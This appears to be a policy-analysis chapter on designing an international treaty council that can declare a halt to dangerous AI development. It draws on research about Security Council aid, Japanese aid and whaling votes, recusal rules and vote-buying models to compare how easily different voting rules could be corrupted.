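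Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global deliberation in three stages. AI systems would first consult the public worldwide and produce a draft within months. People would then deliberate with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly convened by the United Nations. The result would be a statement of principles about what AI should and should not do. No court could enforce it, and its power would rest on persuasion. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate daily. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies.

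An assembly like this could not make a halt finding as treaties would define one, because nobody would have to obey its decisions. It could still help decide where to set the capability trigger, and its support would make a finding harder for a government to dismiss.

A panel drawn by lot can claim legitimacy because no government appointed its members, no company pays them, and they resemble the people who would live with the result. Landemore concedes that the online consultation would have limited legitimacy because its users might not represent humanity. She answers that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. Her argument is weaker for a halt than for a statement of principles, since a company that loses a year's work cannot wait for later generations to correct the process.

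Random panels have already been used in public policy. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites four panels of 200 people each that the European Union had drawn at random. In 2024 Taiwan used a random panel to address fraudulent advertisements made with AI. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and, from thousands of volunteers, drew 447 people who matched the population. Tang says they sat in groups of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine. According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, 85 per cent of the assembly supported measures such as making platforms liable for losses, and the law passed with support from several parties.

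That question was about what the rules should be, but a halt finding depends on what an AI system can do, and advocates of experts object to having an assembly judge that. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are suited to setting norms about safety and responsibility but not to diagnosing a technical incident. Diagnosis needs speed and specialist knowledge, and giving an assembly the necessary details could be dangerous, for example if they included test results showing how a model helps to build a weapon.

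When randomly drawn citizens rely on specialists, the specialists become the people worth bribing. Michigan's redistricting commission, which voters created in 2018, chooses its members through three rounds of random draws and has the final say on electoral maps. Bagenstos (2026), in *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, calls the commission's first round of maps an overall success. The commissioners were mostly political outsiders, and the maps scored very well on fairness between the parties. But a federal court struck down several Detroit-area districts as racial gerrymanders. Against their own judgement and the objections of Detroit residents, the commissioners had deferred almost entirely to voting rights experts, who wrongly told them to keep the Black share of voting-age residents between 35 and 45 per cent.

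Bagenstos helped to draft the amendment that created the commission and is not a neutral judge of it, but the commission had a clear weakness. The amendment strictly excluded political insiders without putting comparable limits on advisers, and the commission hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights. Nobody bribed the experts, but a buyer facing such a commission could ignore the random draw and try to influence that lawyer. A lay panel on AI would need at least two separately chosen teams of testers who could contradict each other in front of it.

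Advocates of decisions by states object instead that a government has to answer for the consequences of a halt, while randomly chosen citizens do not. The United States would also suspect panel members of wanting a halt before they had seen any evidence. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Trump, rejecting calls for a slowdown, told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A member's opinion about the pace of AI is separate from their judgement of one system's test results, but it could sway that judgement when the results were ambiguous.

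A temporary assembly also leaves nobody to defend its decision after it disbands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on randomly selected groups and their deliberations, and should study lasting democratic publics instead. A halt lasting years would need the support of such a public, which an assembly could help form but not replace.

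Choosing citizens by lot does not remove every means of pressure either. A state cannot cut an individual's foreign aid, but it can offer them money or a visa, or threaten their relatives, and a citizen of an authoritarian country may have little freedom to contradict their government. An assembly that meets for weeks also gives a buyer more time to influence its members. Both problems are smaller if the members set general rules before anyone knows which company or country a finding will affect.

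### Elected seats on the Security Council

Some seats on the UN Security Council rotate, but everyone knows in advance who will vote. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. The General Assembly elects five of them each year, now in June, and they take their seats on the following 1 January.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tested whether rotating seats on the UN Security Council attract aid. They used data on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. Influential countries win seats more often and may get more aid anyway, so comparing members with non-members could mislead. They therefore compared each country's aid in its years on the council with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide changes in aid and for regional trends.

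American aid rose by 59 per cent on average while a country served on the Council. UN aid rose by 8 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. For a typical developing country, this meant an extra $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

The timing of American aid counts against two other explanations for its rise. One is that serving on the Council might draw attention to a country's needs, and the other is that a country becoming more engaged with the world might win both a seat and more aid. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before the election, rose in the election year, roughly doubled in the second year of service, and fell back to about its old level afterwards, even though a country's needs would not vanish when its term ended.

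Kuziemko and Werker also sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, they got nearly 170 per cent more, or about $45 million extra. A country campaigns for its seat years in advance and can't predict a war, so the value of its term is largely a matter of luck.

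The 170 per cent figure is sensitive to the study's logarithmic scale, which exaggerates moves from zero to a small sum, and many country-years had no aid. When Kuziemko and Werker drop the country-years without aid, the increase in aid during busy years shrinks to about 40 per cent, which is still statistically significant. A buyer's usual payment may therefore be smaller than the 170 per cent figure suggests.

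Some of the money went through UNICEF, the UN children's fund, whose aid to members rose by 63 per cent in busy years. Aid from most other UN agencies showed no clear pattern. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. A favour is easier to hide when the money comes through an international agency, because it looks more neutral than a direct grant.

The study could not show that the money changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without it, and governments seldom put a resolution to a vote until they know it will pass. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly promised elected members large rewards for supporting a resolution that never came to a vote. Threats are even harder to detect from average aid. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War. Such a cut lowers the average,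 even though it is also a form of vote buying.

Later work extends the pattern to other lenders. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found in 2009 that elected members of the Council were more likely to get loans from the International Monetary Fund, and that the World Bank approved more projects for them. In 2015 they reported that the Fund attached about 30 per cent fewer conditions to members' loans. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found in 2010 that countries elected to the Council went on to grow more slowly than similar countries and became less democratic, so a government may gain from selling its vote even when its citizens are worse off.

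A halt council with nine rotating seats would be an easier target than the Security Council. A buyer would need to pay only the few members in office, and could start as soon as they appeared on the timetable. Kuziemko and Werker note that Congress can set a minimum amount of aid for a country and require its delivery within 30 days, so the months between a member's election and the start of its term would give a buyer more than enough time.

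If panel seats rotate on a published timetable, an AI developer could delay finishing a training run or handing over a model for testing until the panel includes states friendly to its government. Elected members of the Security Council, whose seats also rotate, cannot time a war to fall within their term. Drawing the panel at random after the test results arrive would stop developers from choosing their panel. Rotation does give small states time to train a delegate and hire advisers before their turn, which a draw does not. Putting the whole pool through the same training every year would give a drawn panel most of that benefit, but it would cost more.

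Kuziemko and Werker could trace the American payments because the United States publishes its aid figures by country and year. China publishes no comparable record, so anyone doing a similar study of Chinese loans to members of a halt council would have to start from estimates.

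## Disclosure of aid and recusal of interested states

A halt treaty could require every member to disclose the aid it gives and receives, as the United States does for its own aid, so that anyone could compare the aid a government receives with its votes. It could also require recusal, barring states with a direct interest from voting. The International Whaling Commission has long faced accusations about aid, and the UN Charter has a recusal rule that the Security Council stopped applying decades ago.

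### Japan's aid and the whaling votes

In July 2001 Masayuki Komatsu of Japan's Fisheries Agency told Australian television that Japan, unlike Australia, had no military power to send abroad. "Our means is diplomatic communication and Overseas Development Assistance," he said. According to *JAPAN* (Karmiol 2001), the agency later circulated a memo saying there was "no truth" to the remarks. Also in July, Lester Bird, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, said openly that his government would support Japan on whaling in return for assistance, and that he was "not going to be a hypocrite".

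Bird's admission made no visible difference to Antigua's voting. The country sided with Japan on at least 80 per cent of proposals in every year from 2001 to 2006, according to the voting records in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel 2015). Publicity deters a state from selling its vote only if the state is ashamed of the sale or somebody punishes it.

Most of the other evidence is about timing. The Phnom Penh Post reports that Japan and Cambodia signed an aid agreement worth $59 million on 12 June 2006. Six days later Cambodia, a new member of the commission, voted for the declaration that criticised the whaling ban. The declaration passed by 33 votes to 32, so Cambodia's vote was pivotal. But governments seldom negotiate a programme of that size in a week, and Japan had many reasons to help Cambodia.

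In 2010, reporters from the Sunday Times posed as agents of a billionaire conservationist and offered aid to governments that would change sides on whaling. St Kitts and Nevis, the Marshall Islands, Kiribati, Grenada, Guinea and Ivory Coast all entered negotiations, according to the extract in Outside the Beltway's *Japan Accused Of Bribing Nations To Lift Ban On Whaling*. Guinea's top fisheries official said that Japan usually gave his minister at least $1,000 a day in cash during meetings, through its fisheries agency, its aid agency and a fisheries foundation.

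The officials were bargaining when they said this. They had a reason to exaggerate, because they told the reporters that any offer had to beat what Japan already gave. The hotel bill of Anthony Liverpool, the Antiguan diplomat who was acting chairman that year, is better evidence. The newspaper traced the card that prepaid his $6,000 bill to a Japanese travel company in Houston. When asked, he said he had taken money from Japanese interests but that there was "nothing extremely odd about that", according to the Associated Press story *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* in the Jamaica Observer.

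Japan denied wrongdoing. Its foreign ministry said the government did not pay any other members' costs at the commission, FiskerForum reported. A fisheries official told the Associated Press that supporting developing countries was national policy and that he did not regard aid as a bribe.

Komatsu made Japan's best argument in a statement that Scoop published as *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002): "Just try and find a developing country that doesn't receive aid from Japan." The figures he released showed $7,028 million for India, which opposed whaling, and $31 million for St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. He put the ratio at 187 to 1, but his figures give about 225 to 1.

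Those totals are weak evidence for or against vote buying. India had about a billion people and St Vincent about 110,000, so India received roughly $7 a head and St Vincent nearly $300. That gap doesn't prove vote buying either, because small countries generally get more aid per head however they vote. A better test is whether Japan's aid to a country changes when its vote does.

### Following one country's aid as its vote changes

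Dippel made that comparison with voting records from 1991 to 2006 and aid figures that began in 1982 for most countries. Japan supported whaling throughout, and Britain, France and the United States opposed it, so the donors never changed sides but many recipients did. Dippel counted a recipient as voting with Japan in any year in which it agreed with Japan on more than 75 per cent of proposals. In simplified form, the model is:

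aid(i, j, t) = u(i, j) + v(j, t) + [a × Pro(j) + b × Anti(j)] × Vote(i, t) + controls + error

The left side is the aid per head that country i receives from donor j in year t. Vote is 1 in years when the recipient votes with Japan and 0 otherwise, Pro is 1 for Japan, and Anti is 1 for the other three donors. The term u accounts for lasting ties between two countries, such as colonial history, and v accounts for changes in a donor's whole budget. The coefficient a is the change in Japanese aid when a country votes with Japan, and b is the change in aid from the opposing donors.

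Dippel estimated *a* at about $11 per head a year, whichever controls he used. Japan gave an average of $7 per head across all 148 recipients. His estimate of *b* ranged from −$8 to −$12.

The timing supports the accusation against Japan. Its aid to a country did not rise in the years before that country joined the pro-whaling side, but was about $9 per head higher one year after the switch and about $18 higher from the second year on. For Dominica, with about 70,000 people, $18 per head is about $1.3 million a year.

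Aid from Britain, France and the United States began falling three or four years before countries switched to Japan's side, so the cuts may have pushed them towards Japan rather than punished them for joining it. When Dippel controlled for the earlier decline, the fall after the switch disappeared in the full sample, but some of it remained among countries that were already members.

A few small Caribbean islands had the most influence on the Japanese estimate, and when Dippel measured aid in proportional terms, the link was statistically significant in only some versions. A government that grew friendlier to Japan for other reasons might have voted with Japan and received more aid. But that explanation would have to account for why aid rose only after the vote changed.

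Dippel's study replaced weaker evidence linking whaling votes to Japanese aid, which came from Miller and Dolsak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007) and from Jonathan Strand and John Tuman's study of very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Dippel objected that both studies looked only at Japanese aid, so they could not show whether other donors' aid had moved in the same way, and that neither measured the reward for joining the commission. When he repeated their analyses, neither result held up after standard corrections, such as comparing each country only with itself.

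### The commission's two attempts at transparency

Days after Bird's remark, members of the International Whaling Commission adopted *Resolution 2001-1* (2001) at their meeting. It invokes good faith and transparency, and endorses every country's freedom to take part "without undue interference or coercion". It does not require governments to report aid, and it provides for no investigator or penalty. Japan and its critics could both support it, since each accused the other of coercion.

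Reports of vote trading continued. In 2006 the anti-corruption group Transparency International asked the International Whaling Commission to set up a way to investigate them (Figari, *Vote trading threatens the integrity of the International Whaling Commission*).

The 2011 rule was narrower but could be enforced. Until then, members could pay their dues in cash. The secretariat received more than $27,000 that way in 2009 and was uneasy about handling it, according to OrcaLab's *IWC 2011 Day Two* (2011). Britain proposed that members pay by bank transfer from government accounts. The International Whaling Commission adopted the change in *Resolution 2011-1* (2011), along with other amendments to its procedures, and asked the secretariat for ways to help poorer members attend meetings.

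The rule was a response to Sunday Times allegations that Japan had paid Guinea's travel costs and its dues of nearly €9,000, and that Britain had paid about €11,000 for Belize, which then cast a decisive vote against whaling, according to Deutsche Welle's *Whaling commission moves toward transparency* (2011). Iceland, St Kitts and Nevis, and Antigua spent a whole day criticizing the proposals in detail, the campaign group EIA wrote. The package passed by consensus only after its sponsors dropped a plan to let campaigners speak more often, which Denmark had opposed on Greenland's behalf.

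A bank transfer shows which government account the dues came from, so the rule would catch a foreign official who brought cash to pay them. It would not catch a donor that gave Guinea €9,000 for a fish market, which would free €9,000 of Guinea's own money for the dues. The rule's effect can't be measured from Dippel's data, because members had largely stopped voting on contested questions in 2007.

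A halt treaty should still copy the rule, because it costs honest members almost nothing and closes the cheapest route to buying attendance.

### Payments that aid figures miss

If a halt treaty required every council member to publish all the aid it received, researchers could run Dippel's comparison on halt votes. But they would need years of votes, and a single missed halt might be enough to cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

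Japan's aid rose mainly one and two years after a country changed its vote. If a member sold its vote for a future loan, a register would show nothing unusual on the day of a halt vote. Reporting would have to continue for several years, and the treaty would need a remedy that would still be useful by then. The treaty could require a new test of the system, but the developer might already have trained two successors.

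Threats leave even less trace, because a government's aid does not change if it gives in. Dippel cites a report that the United States pressed Japan to accept the whaling ban in the early 1980s by threatening to bar it from American fishing grounds, a threat that would not have appeared in any table of aid.

Donors can also reward votes through international lenders. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, which examines American rewards for Security Council votes between 1960 and 2015, finds that the United States paid allies in bilateral aid and rewarded other countries through loans from the International Monetary Fund. According to JOP Blog's *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, it used the Fund because voters at home dislike seeing their taxes go to hostile governments. A register would therefore need to cover lenders in which a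 host state has a large say, although it could not show who had asked for a loan.

Eldar points out that states often trade a vote on one issue for a vote on another, sometimes in another institution. Such a trade involves no money. In votes on AI, a state could also be offered a licence to import advanced chips, a data centre or early access to a model. A register would include these only if the treaty listed each one.

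Aid can also influence who sits on a council. Uzonyi finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win election to the Security Council. If governments elected a halt council, a host state could use aid to win seats for itself and friendly states without buying any vote on a finding.

Disclosure can also help buyers. The officials whom the Sunday Times filmed used what Japan gave as their starting price, and a public register would give every rival bidder that information. Eldar expects reputational risk to deter vote trading only weakly. Campaigners who shame governments also have their own interests, so they may shame a government for an honest vote.

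A duty to report offers would work faster than a register of payments. Before the vote, each member would have to tell the council about any offer or threat tied to the finding. Most sellers would keep quiet, but a buyer that needed four votes would have to trust every member it approached to do the same, including those that refused.

### The Security Council's duty to abstain

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, under which the Security Council imposes sanctions or authorises force. A permanent member at war with its neighbour must therefore abstain on a call to negotiate but may veto sanctions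 against itself. A halt finding obliges states to act, so a treaty that copied Article 27(3) word for word would exempt the decisions that most need an abstention rule.

By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution. The duty to abstain therefore removes an interested member's veto, but the resolution still needs nine votes in favour.

According to Security Council Report's *S/PV.7*, the Netherlands asked at the Council's seventh meeting, in 1946, whether the parties to the dispute under discussion could vote. In the early years, members sometimes followed the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. The last example Opinio Juris gives is from 1960, when Argentina abstained on its complaint that Israeli agents had seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on its territory. When France circulated a draft resolution in August 2008 calling for an end to the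 fighting between Russia and Georgia, Opinio Juris thought it unlikely that anybody would invoke the rule against Russia.

The Charter does not define a "dispute" or a "party", or say who decides what counts as either. Members can call a quarrel a "situation" or avoid stating which chapter a resolution falls under, and a permanent member could try to veto a decision that went against it. Each of the five permanent members also has reason not to invoke the rule, since it could be the next one barred from voting.

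In November 2022 Russia used the complaints procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention to ask the Council to investigate its claim that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. There is a strong argument that such a decision falls under Chapter VI, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but Russia voted for its own complaint and the United States voted against it. Neither vote changed the outcome, because the draft got only two votes in favour. This dispute is a closer parallel to a halt vote than a border war would be, because it was about whether a state had broken a technical treaty.

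Australia and Ukraine called for the rule's return in 2014, and many more governments have done so since Russia vetoed resolutions on its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the Pact for the Future, agreed in September 2024, UN members called for full implementation of Article 27(3), according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). One option is a General Assembly resolution that defines "party to a dispute". Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft in March 2026, according to the blog pc93.

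Such a resolution could not bind the Council, though it could embarrass a member that voted on its own case. РАПСИ's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, rejected attempts to present the veto as a defect or a procedural obstacle. She said that the UN's founders had created the veto to take account of the permanent members' positions.

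All five permanent members accepted Article 27(3) in 1945 and later ignored it, which suggests that a recusal rule should not depend on the interested state's cooperation. The chemical weapons convention bars the accuser and the accused from voting on a challenge inspection, and the request identifies both states. A halt treaty could similarly require the official who counts the votes to exclude the barred state's ballot.

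### Which states have an interest in a halt finding

The clearest case for recusal is the state that hosts the developer, but the treaty needs to define "hosts", because a company might have its headquarters in one country and train its model in another. If the treaty barred every state whose territory contained the chips from voting, a developer could spread a training run across data centres in four countries that usually supported halts, and all four would lose their votes. A developer's headquarters is harder to move at short notice.

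A rival has the opposite interest, since a false halt would let its own companies catch up. If the treaty barred only the host from voting, China could vote on findings against American companies while the United States could not. Barring both countries from voting in every case would treat them equally, but neither is likely to join a council that makes the most important decisions about its industry without its vote.

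Applying recusal to the MIRI draft agreement would leave China alone to decide whether to veto the technical body's pause of an American run. If the pause covered runs in both the United States and China, the technical body's decision would be final because neither country could vote.

Other states have a weaker interest because they may own shares in the developer, sell it electricity, buy its models or rely on its government for protection. A similar argument has begun over who must abstain under Article 27(3). *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) applies that duty to Russia's veto of a 2024 resolution on the war in Sudan, which all fourteen other members supported. Russia was not formally a party to the war, so the argument depends on whether a state can become one by backing a side. If a halt treaty defined interest as broadly, a state that supplied the developer's chips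 would also have to recuse itself.

The broadest rule would bar every recipient of a host state's aid. But as Komatsu said of Japan, it is hard to find a developing country that gets nothing from a major donor. Barring every country that receives aid from the United States or China would leave a council of mostly rich countries deciding for everybody else, and poor countries would have little reason to accept its findings.

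### How barring members changes the count

Of the council's 40 members, 30 would affirm a true finding and ten would not. Suppose the treaty bars four members from voting. The table shows how many of the remaining supporters a buyer would have to turn against the finding. In the two middle columns, the finding needs a two-thirds vote to take effect, and in the last two it stands unless three-quarters vote to overturn it.

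| Members barred | To affirm: 27 votes | To affirm: two-thirds of those voting | To overturn: 30 votes | To overturn: three-quarters of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Four opponents of the finding | 4 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Four supporters of the finding | 0 | 3 | 20 | 17 |

When affirming a finding takes a fixed 27 votes, barring opponents has no effect, because they would not have supplied any of the 27. Barring a supporter has the same effect as that supporter voting against the finding. If 30 states support it, barring four of them leaves 26 votes and defeats the finding without a bribe.

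If the threshold is a fraction of those voting, barring four opponents leaves 36 voters, and the finding needs 24 votes. The buyer must then turn seven of the finding's 30 supporters. Barring only the host state would raise the number of bribes needed from four to five, since the finding would need 26 of 39 votes. This is a small gain for a rule that the host state would resent, and the state could still use all its money to bribe other voters.

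Recusal also makes it cheaper to buy a false halt finding. If ten members support an untrue finding and four of its 30 opponents are barred from voting, a buyer needs 14 more votes instead of 17.

A fixed threshold for overturning findings has the opposite problem. If the treaty barred 11 members from voting, the remaining 29 could not reach the 30 votes needed to cancel a finding, however wrong it was. Setting the threshold as a fraction of those voting avoids this, but the treaty should also set a minimum number of eligible voters, because a broad recusal rule could otherwise leave the decision to a few states.

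### Disqualifying a member with a gift

If receiving a host state's aid disqualifies a member from voting, the host state can use aid to remove its opponents' votes. For example, it can give aid to a government it could never persuade, such as one that has campaigned for a halt for years.

Under the fixed threshold of 27, four such gifts would defeat a true finding. If the finding needs two-thirds of those voting, the host would have to disqualify 11 supporters, leaving 19 votes to ten. The host could do either without a secret deal or a broken promise, by publicly announcing gifts such as a debt write-off, a vaccine programme or a lower tariff.

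An ordinary bribe has to outweigh the harm a government expects from a missed halt, but a gift that disqualifies the government from voting only has to be large enough to trigger the recusal rule. A government could refuse the gift, but few would turn down a hospital to keep one vote out of 40, and some benefits, such as a tariff cut, do not need the recipient's consent. Recusal would also give a government willing to sell its vote an even better excuse than abstention, because the treaty would have forbidden it to vote.

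If the treaty also disqualified recipients of the rival's aid, the rival could use the same tactic. It could disqualify the host's closest allies by lending them money just before a false finding came to the council.

The treaty could count only aid that arrived before testing of the system began, or only aid above a member's average over the previous ten years. Both rules would limit last-minute gifts. But a developer's government usually knows that a powerful model is coming long before the testers do, so it could give aid early. The average would also do little against the rewards Dippel found, which came after the vote.

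A safer rule would disqualify states only for ties that an outsider cannot impose on them, such as hosting the developer's headquarters or choosing to buy shares in the company. Members would still disclose aid but would not lose their votes for receiving it. Bought votes would therefore still be counted, and the treaty would have to make them expensive in other ways.

### Disclosure needs votes that people can see

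Dippel could connect Japan's aid to whaling votes because the whaling commission had voted down secret ballots and its records list how each member voted. If the votes had been secret, the aid figures would have shown only that Japan gave Dominica more aid. The halt council has to choose between public votes, which let anyone match payments to votes, and secret votes, which stop the buyer from checking how a member voted.

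Researchers could still look for signs of vote buying under a secret ballot. Kuziemko and Werker's study of aid to Security Council members used the timing of their terms, without voting records. The method requires membership to change, so it would not work on a council whose members are all permanent. Dippel also objects that aid tied to a seat does not prove vote buying, because a donor may be rewarding a member's prominence.

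A register would be more useful against payments that depend on the result. If a host state promised money to every member on condition that the finding failed, aid would rise across the council after the vote, and anyone could see it in the register. The register could not show which governments had voted for the money, but it would give the council a reason to order another test.

The council could also publish individual votes after a delay, perhaps of five years. Citizens and researchers would eventually see how each member voted, and a state that bought a vote would have to wait to check that it was cast as agreed. But a patient state could still promise to pay on publication, and a small government worried about retaliation would have to worry for longer. In AI, the finding would also have lost most of its practical importance after five years.

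Alternatively, an auditor could see both the votes and the aid records in confidence, and report only whether the two were correlated. The votes would stay secret from the public, but the auditor would hold a record of how each member voted, which any vote buyer would want. A council that chose secret ballots would do better not to keep such a record. It could still require members to report offers, because a government can reveal that somebody tried to buy its vote without revealing how it voted.

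## The same halt finding under each rule

Recusal, secret ballots and the other defences each raise the price of some bribes and lower the price of others. To compare them, suppose a true finding and a false one come before the council of 40. Without bribes, 30 members would affirm the true finding and ten would affirm the false one. The table gives the number of members a buyer must win over to get the wrong result, assuming that every member attends and votes unless the treaty bars them.

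| Rule | To get a missed halt | To get a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| 27 votes to affirm | 4 | 17 |
| 21 votes to affirm | 10 | 11 |
| Stands unless 30 vote to overturn | 20 | 1 |
| Stands for 90 days unless 30 vote to overturn, then needs 21 votes to continue | 20 before day 90, 10 on day 90 | 1 before day 90, 11 on day 90 |
| 27 votes to affirm, and one host state has a veto | 0 if that state objects | 17, including that state |
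| 27 votes to affirm, by secret ballot | 4, at a different price each | 17, at a different price each |
| Panel of nine drawn by lot, five votes to affirm | 26 to be certain | 26 to be certain |
| Two-thirds of those voting to affirm, host state barred | 5 | 16 |

### Why one price falls when the other rises

In each of the first three rows, the two figures add up to 21. If a finding needs *a* votes, the buyer of a missed halt has to cut 30 votes to *a* − 1 by turning 31 − *a* members. The buyer of a false halt has to raise ten votes to *a* by turning *a* − 10 members. The sum is 21 for any threshold from 11 to 30. The overturning rule fits the same formula with *a* = 11, because a finding survives whenever 11 members decline to vote against it.

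Changing the threshold therefore cannot make both mistakes more expensive, but better evidence can. If clearer tests led 35 members to recognise the true finding and only five to believe the false one, the bribes needed for the two mistakes would sum to 31. Under simple majority, a missed halt would then take 15 bribes and a false halt 16.

The figure of 1 in the third row depends on exactly 30 members seeing that the finding is false. If 35 saw it, the buyer would need to bribe six, but if only 29 did, the false finding would stand without a bribe.

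A time limit shortens the false halt that one bribe can buy. The buyer can still protect a false finding for 90 days by turning one member, but needs to turn 11 to continue it after that. The time limit also makes a true finding easier to end, because a buyer who can wait 90 days has to turn 10 members instead of 20. For a longer halt, the renewal threshold therefore matters more than the overturning threshold. A treaty that required 27 votes for renewal would bring the figures back to 4 members to end a true finding and 17 to continue a false one.

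Repeated renewals also favour the buyer of a missed halt, who has to win only one of them. Someone protecting a false halt has to win every one, or about eight renewals in two years if the council votes every 90 days. A treaty could reduce this imbalance by making later periods longer than the first.

### Rules that a number describes badly

Counting the members a buyer must bribe is a good way to compare how costly it is to buy a result when the buyer can choose the cheapest members, but a veto removes that choice. If the host state objects to a true finding, the halt is blocked without anyone paying a bribe. To get a false halt, the buyer still has to bribe 17 members, but one of them must be the host, and perhaps no payment would persuade a government to stop its own industry without cause.

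A secret ballot leaves the counts alone and changes the price of each vote. Dal Bó's model gives a way to tell in which direction. Suppose a buyer has to turn *t* members, each of whom loses *L* from a missed halt and a further *S* at home if people see it vote the wrong way. With open voting, the buyer can make pivotal bribes to *t* + 1 members. No vote is then decisive, so it pays each of them only *S*. With secret voting, *S* disappears, but the buyer has to pay *t* members *L* each. Secrecy therefore makes the council more expensive to buy only if

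(*t* + 1) × *S* < *t* × *L*

*S* has to be less than four-fifths of *L* when the buyer needs only four members, but can be up to about 95 per cent of *L* when the buyer needs 20. The table can give no figure because nobody can observe *S* or *L*, and both differ between governments. Dal Bó adds that votes should be public if the buyer has a spy who can see them, because secrecy then hides them only from citizens.

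With the drawn panel, a briber needs 26 bribes to be certain of success, while four give a 14 per cent chance. The figures are the same for missed and false halts because either one takes a simple majority of five out of nine.

Recusal gives exact numbers once the treaty says whom it bars, but they depend heavily on the voting rule used with it. Barring the host changes little under a two-thirds rule. If the finding stands unless 30 members vote to overturn it, barring the host raises the number of members who must be bribed to cause a missed halt from 20 to 21. But it also leaves only 29 opponents of the false finding able to vote, so that finding stands without a bribe.

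### What the same votes would cost

Counting members also overstates the price if the buyer spreads small bribes widely, as in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model. When each member's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the cheapest plan is to bribe everyone available. If the buyer needs *m* of 30 members, the cost is *m* times the chance that exactly *m* accept when each accepts with probability *m*/30. The next table applies this formula to the council.

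| Rule | Missed halt: members needed | Total cost | False halt: members needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 votes to affirm | 4 | 0.84 | 17 | 2.48 |
| 21 votes to affirm | 10 | 1.53 | 11 | 1.65 |
| 30 votes to overturn | 20 | 3.06 | 1 | 0.37 |

The rules stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. A missed halt requires five times as many members under the third rule as under the first, but costs less than four times as much. A buyer could hardly make 30 public offers unnoticed, so these costs are closer to a lower limit than to a forecast.

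Louis-Sidois and Musolff also compare voting all at once with voting in turn. Voting in turn makes a small committee more expensive to buy and a large one cheaper, although it also raises the price when the threshold is very high or very low. A council of 40 that decides by simple majority should probably vote all at once, while a panel of nine might do better voting in turn.

A treaty's drafters could also ignore prices and compare how many incorruptible members each rule needs. Protecting a true finding from any buyer takes 27 under the 27-vote rule, 21 under simple majority and 11 under the overturning rule. Keeping out a false finding takes 14 under the 27-vote rule, 20 under simple majority and 30 under the overturning rule.

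### When the outvoted state can simply refuse

All these figures assume that the losers obey the vote. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model an organisation in which nobody can force the losers to obey. Its members vote repeatedly on whether to take a joint action, which gives each member a benefit *B* only if all take part. Taking part costs some members less than *B* and others more. The members choose their voting rule before they know which side of future votes they will be on.

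If somebody could enforce the results, the best rule would usually be a majority of some size, since members would gain more from the votes they won than they lost from the others. Without enforcement, an outvoted member with a high cost *H* saves *H* − *B* by refusing to take part. The others then stop cooperating, so it loses the value of all future cooperation. It complies if

*H* − *B* ≤ [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × *U*

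Here *U* is what one round of voting is worth to a member on average, and *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the member values the next round compared with this one. Majority voting works if the condition holds. Otherwise only unanimity works, because under it a member never has to act against its own interest.

There is no useful middle ground. Raising the threshold for affirming a finding from 21 votes to 27 means members are outvoted less often, which might persuade a state to join, but it would not make that state more likely to obey a finding after losing the vote.

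The condition is harder to meet when votes are rare. Suppose a government values next year at 90 per cent of this year. If the council makes one important decision a year, *d* is 0.9, and the government will accept a loss of up to nine times *U*. If the council makes one such decision every five years, *d* is about 0.59 and the limit falls to about 1.4 times *U*. Maggi and Morelli also find a range in which the best arrangement is majority rule for minor issues and unanimity for the issues members feel most strongly about.

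Halt findings would be rare, and few issues would matter more to a host state, so the model points towards unanimity. The value of future cooperation may also collapse when a government expects its next model to make it dominant, because it then has less reason to care what its partners think. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke argues that a reputation for keeping agreements is worth most if states with and without advanced AI go on gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

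There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. A host state that believes the finding is less tempted to defect, because it would be exposed to the dangerous system too. The treaty could also give the council more to do, such as allocating chips or sharing safety research, so that a state that ignored a halt would lose benefits every year.

Maggi and Morelli show that payments to outvoted members can also help majority rule survive in some cases where it would otherwise fail, though not when members care very little about the future. The members who supported the action pay, and they may refuse. Some members may also vote against an action they favour in order to collect the payment. A halt treaty could limit such votes by compensating only the host state, however it voted. Compensation would make a false halt less harmful to the host, and the governments that voted for the halt would pay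 for it.

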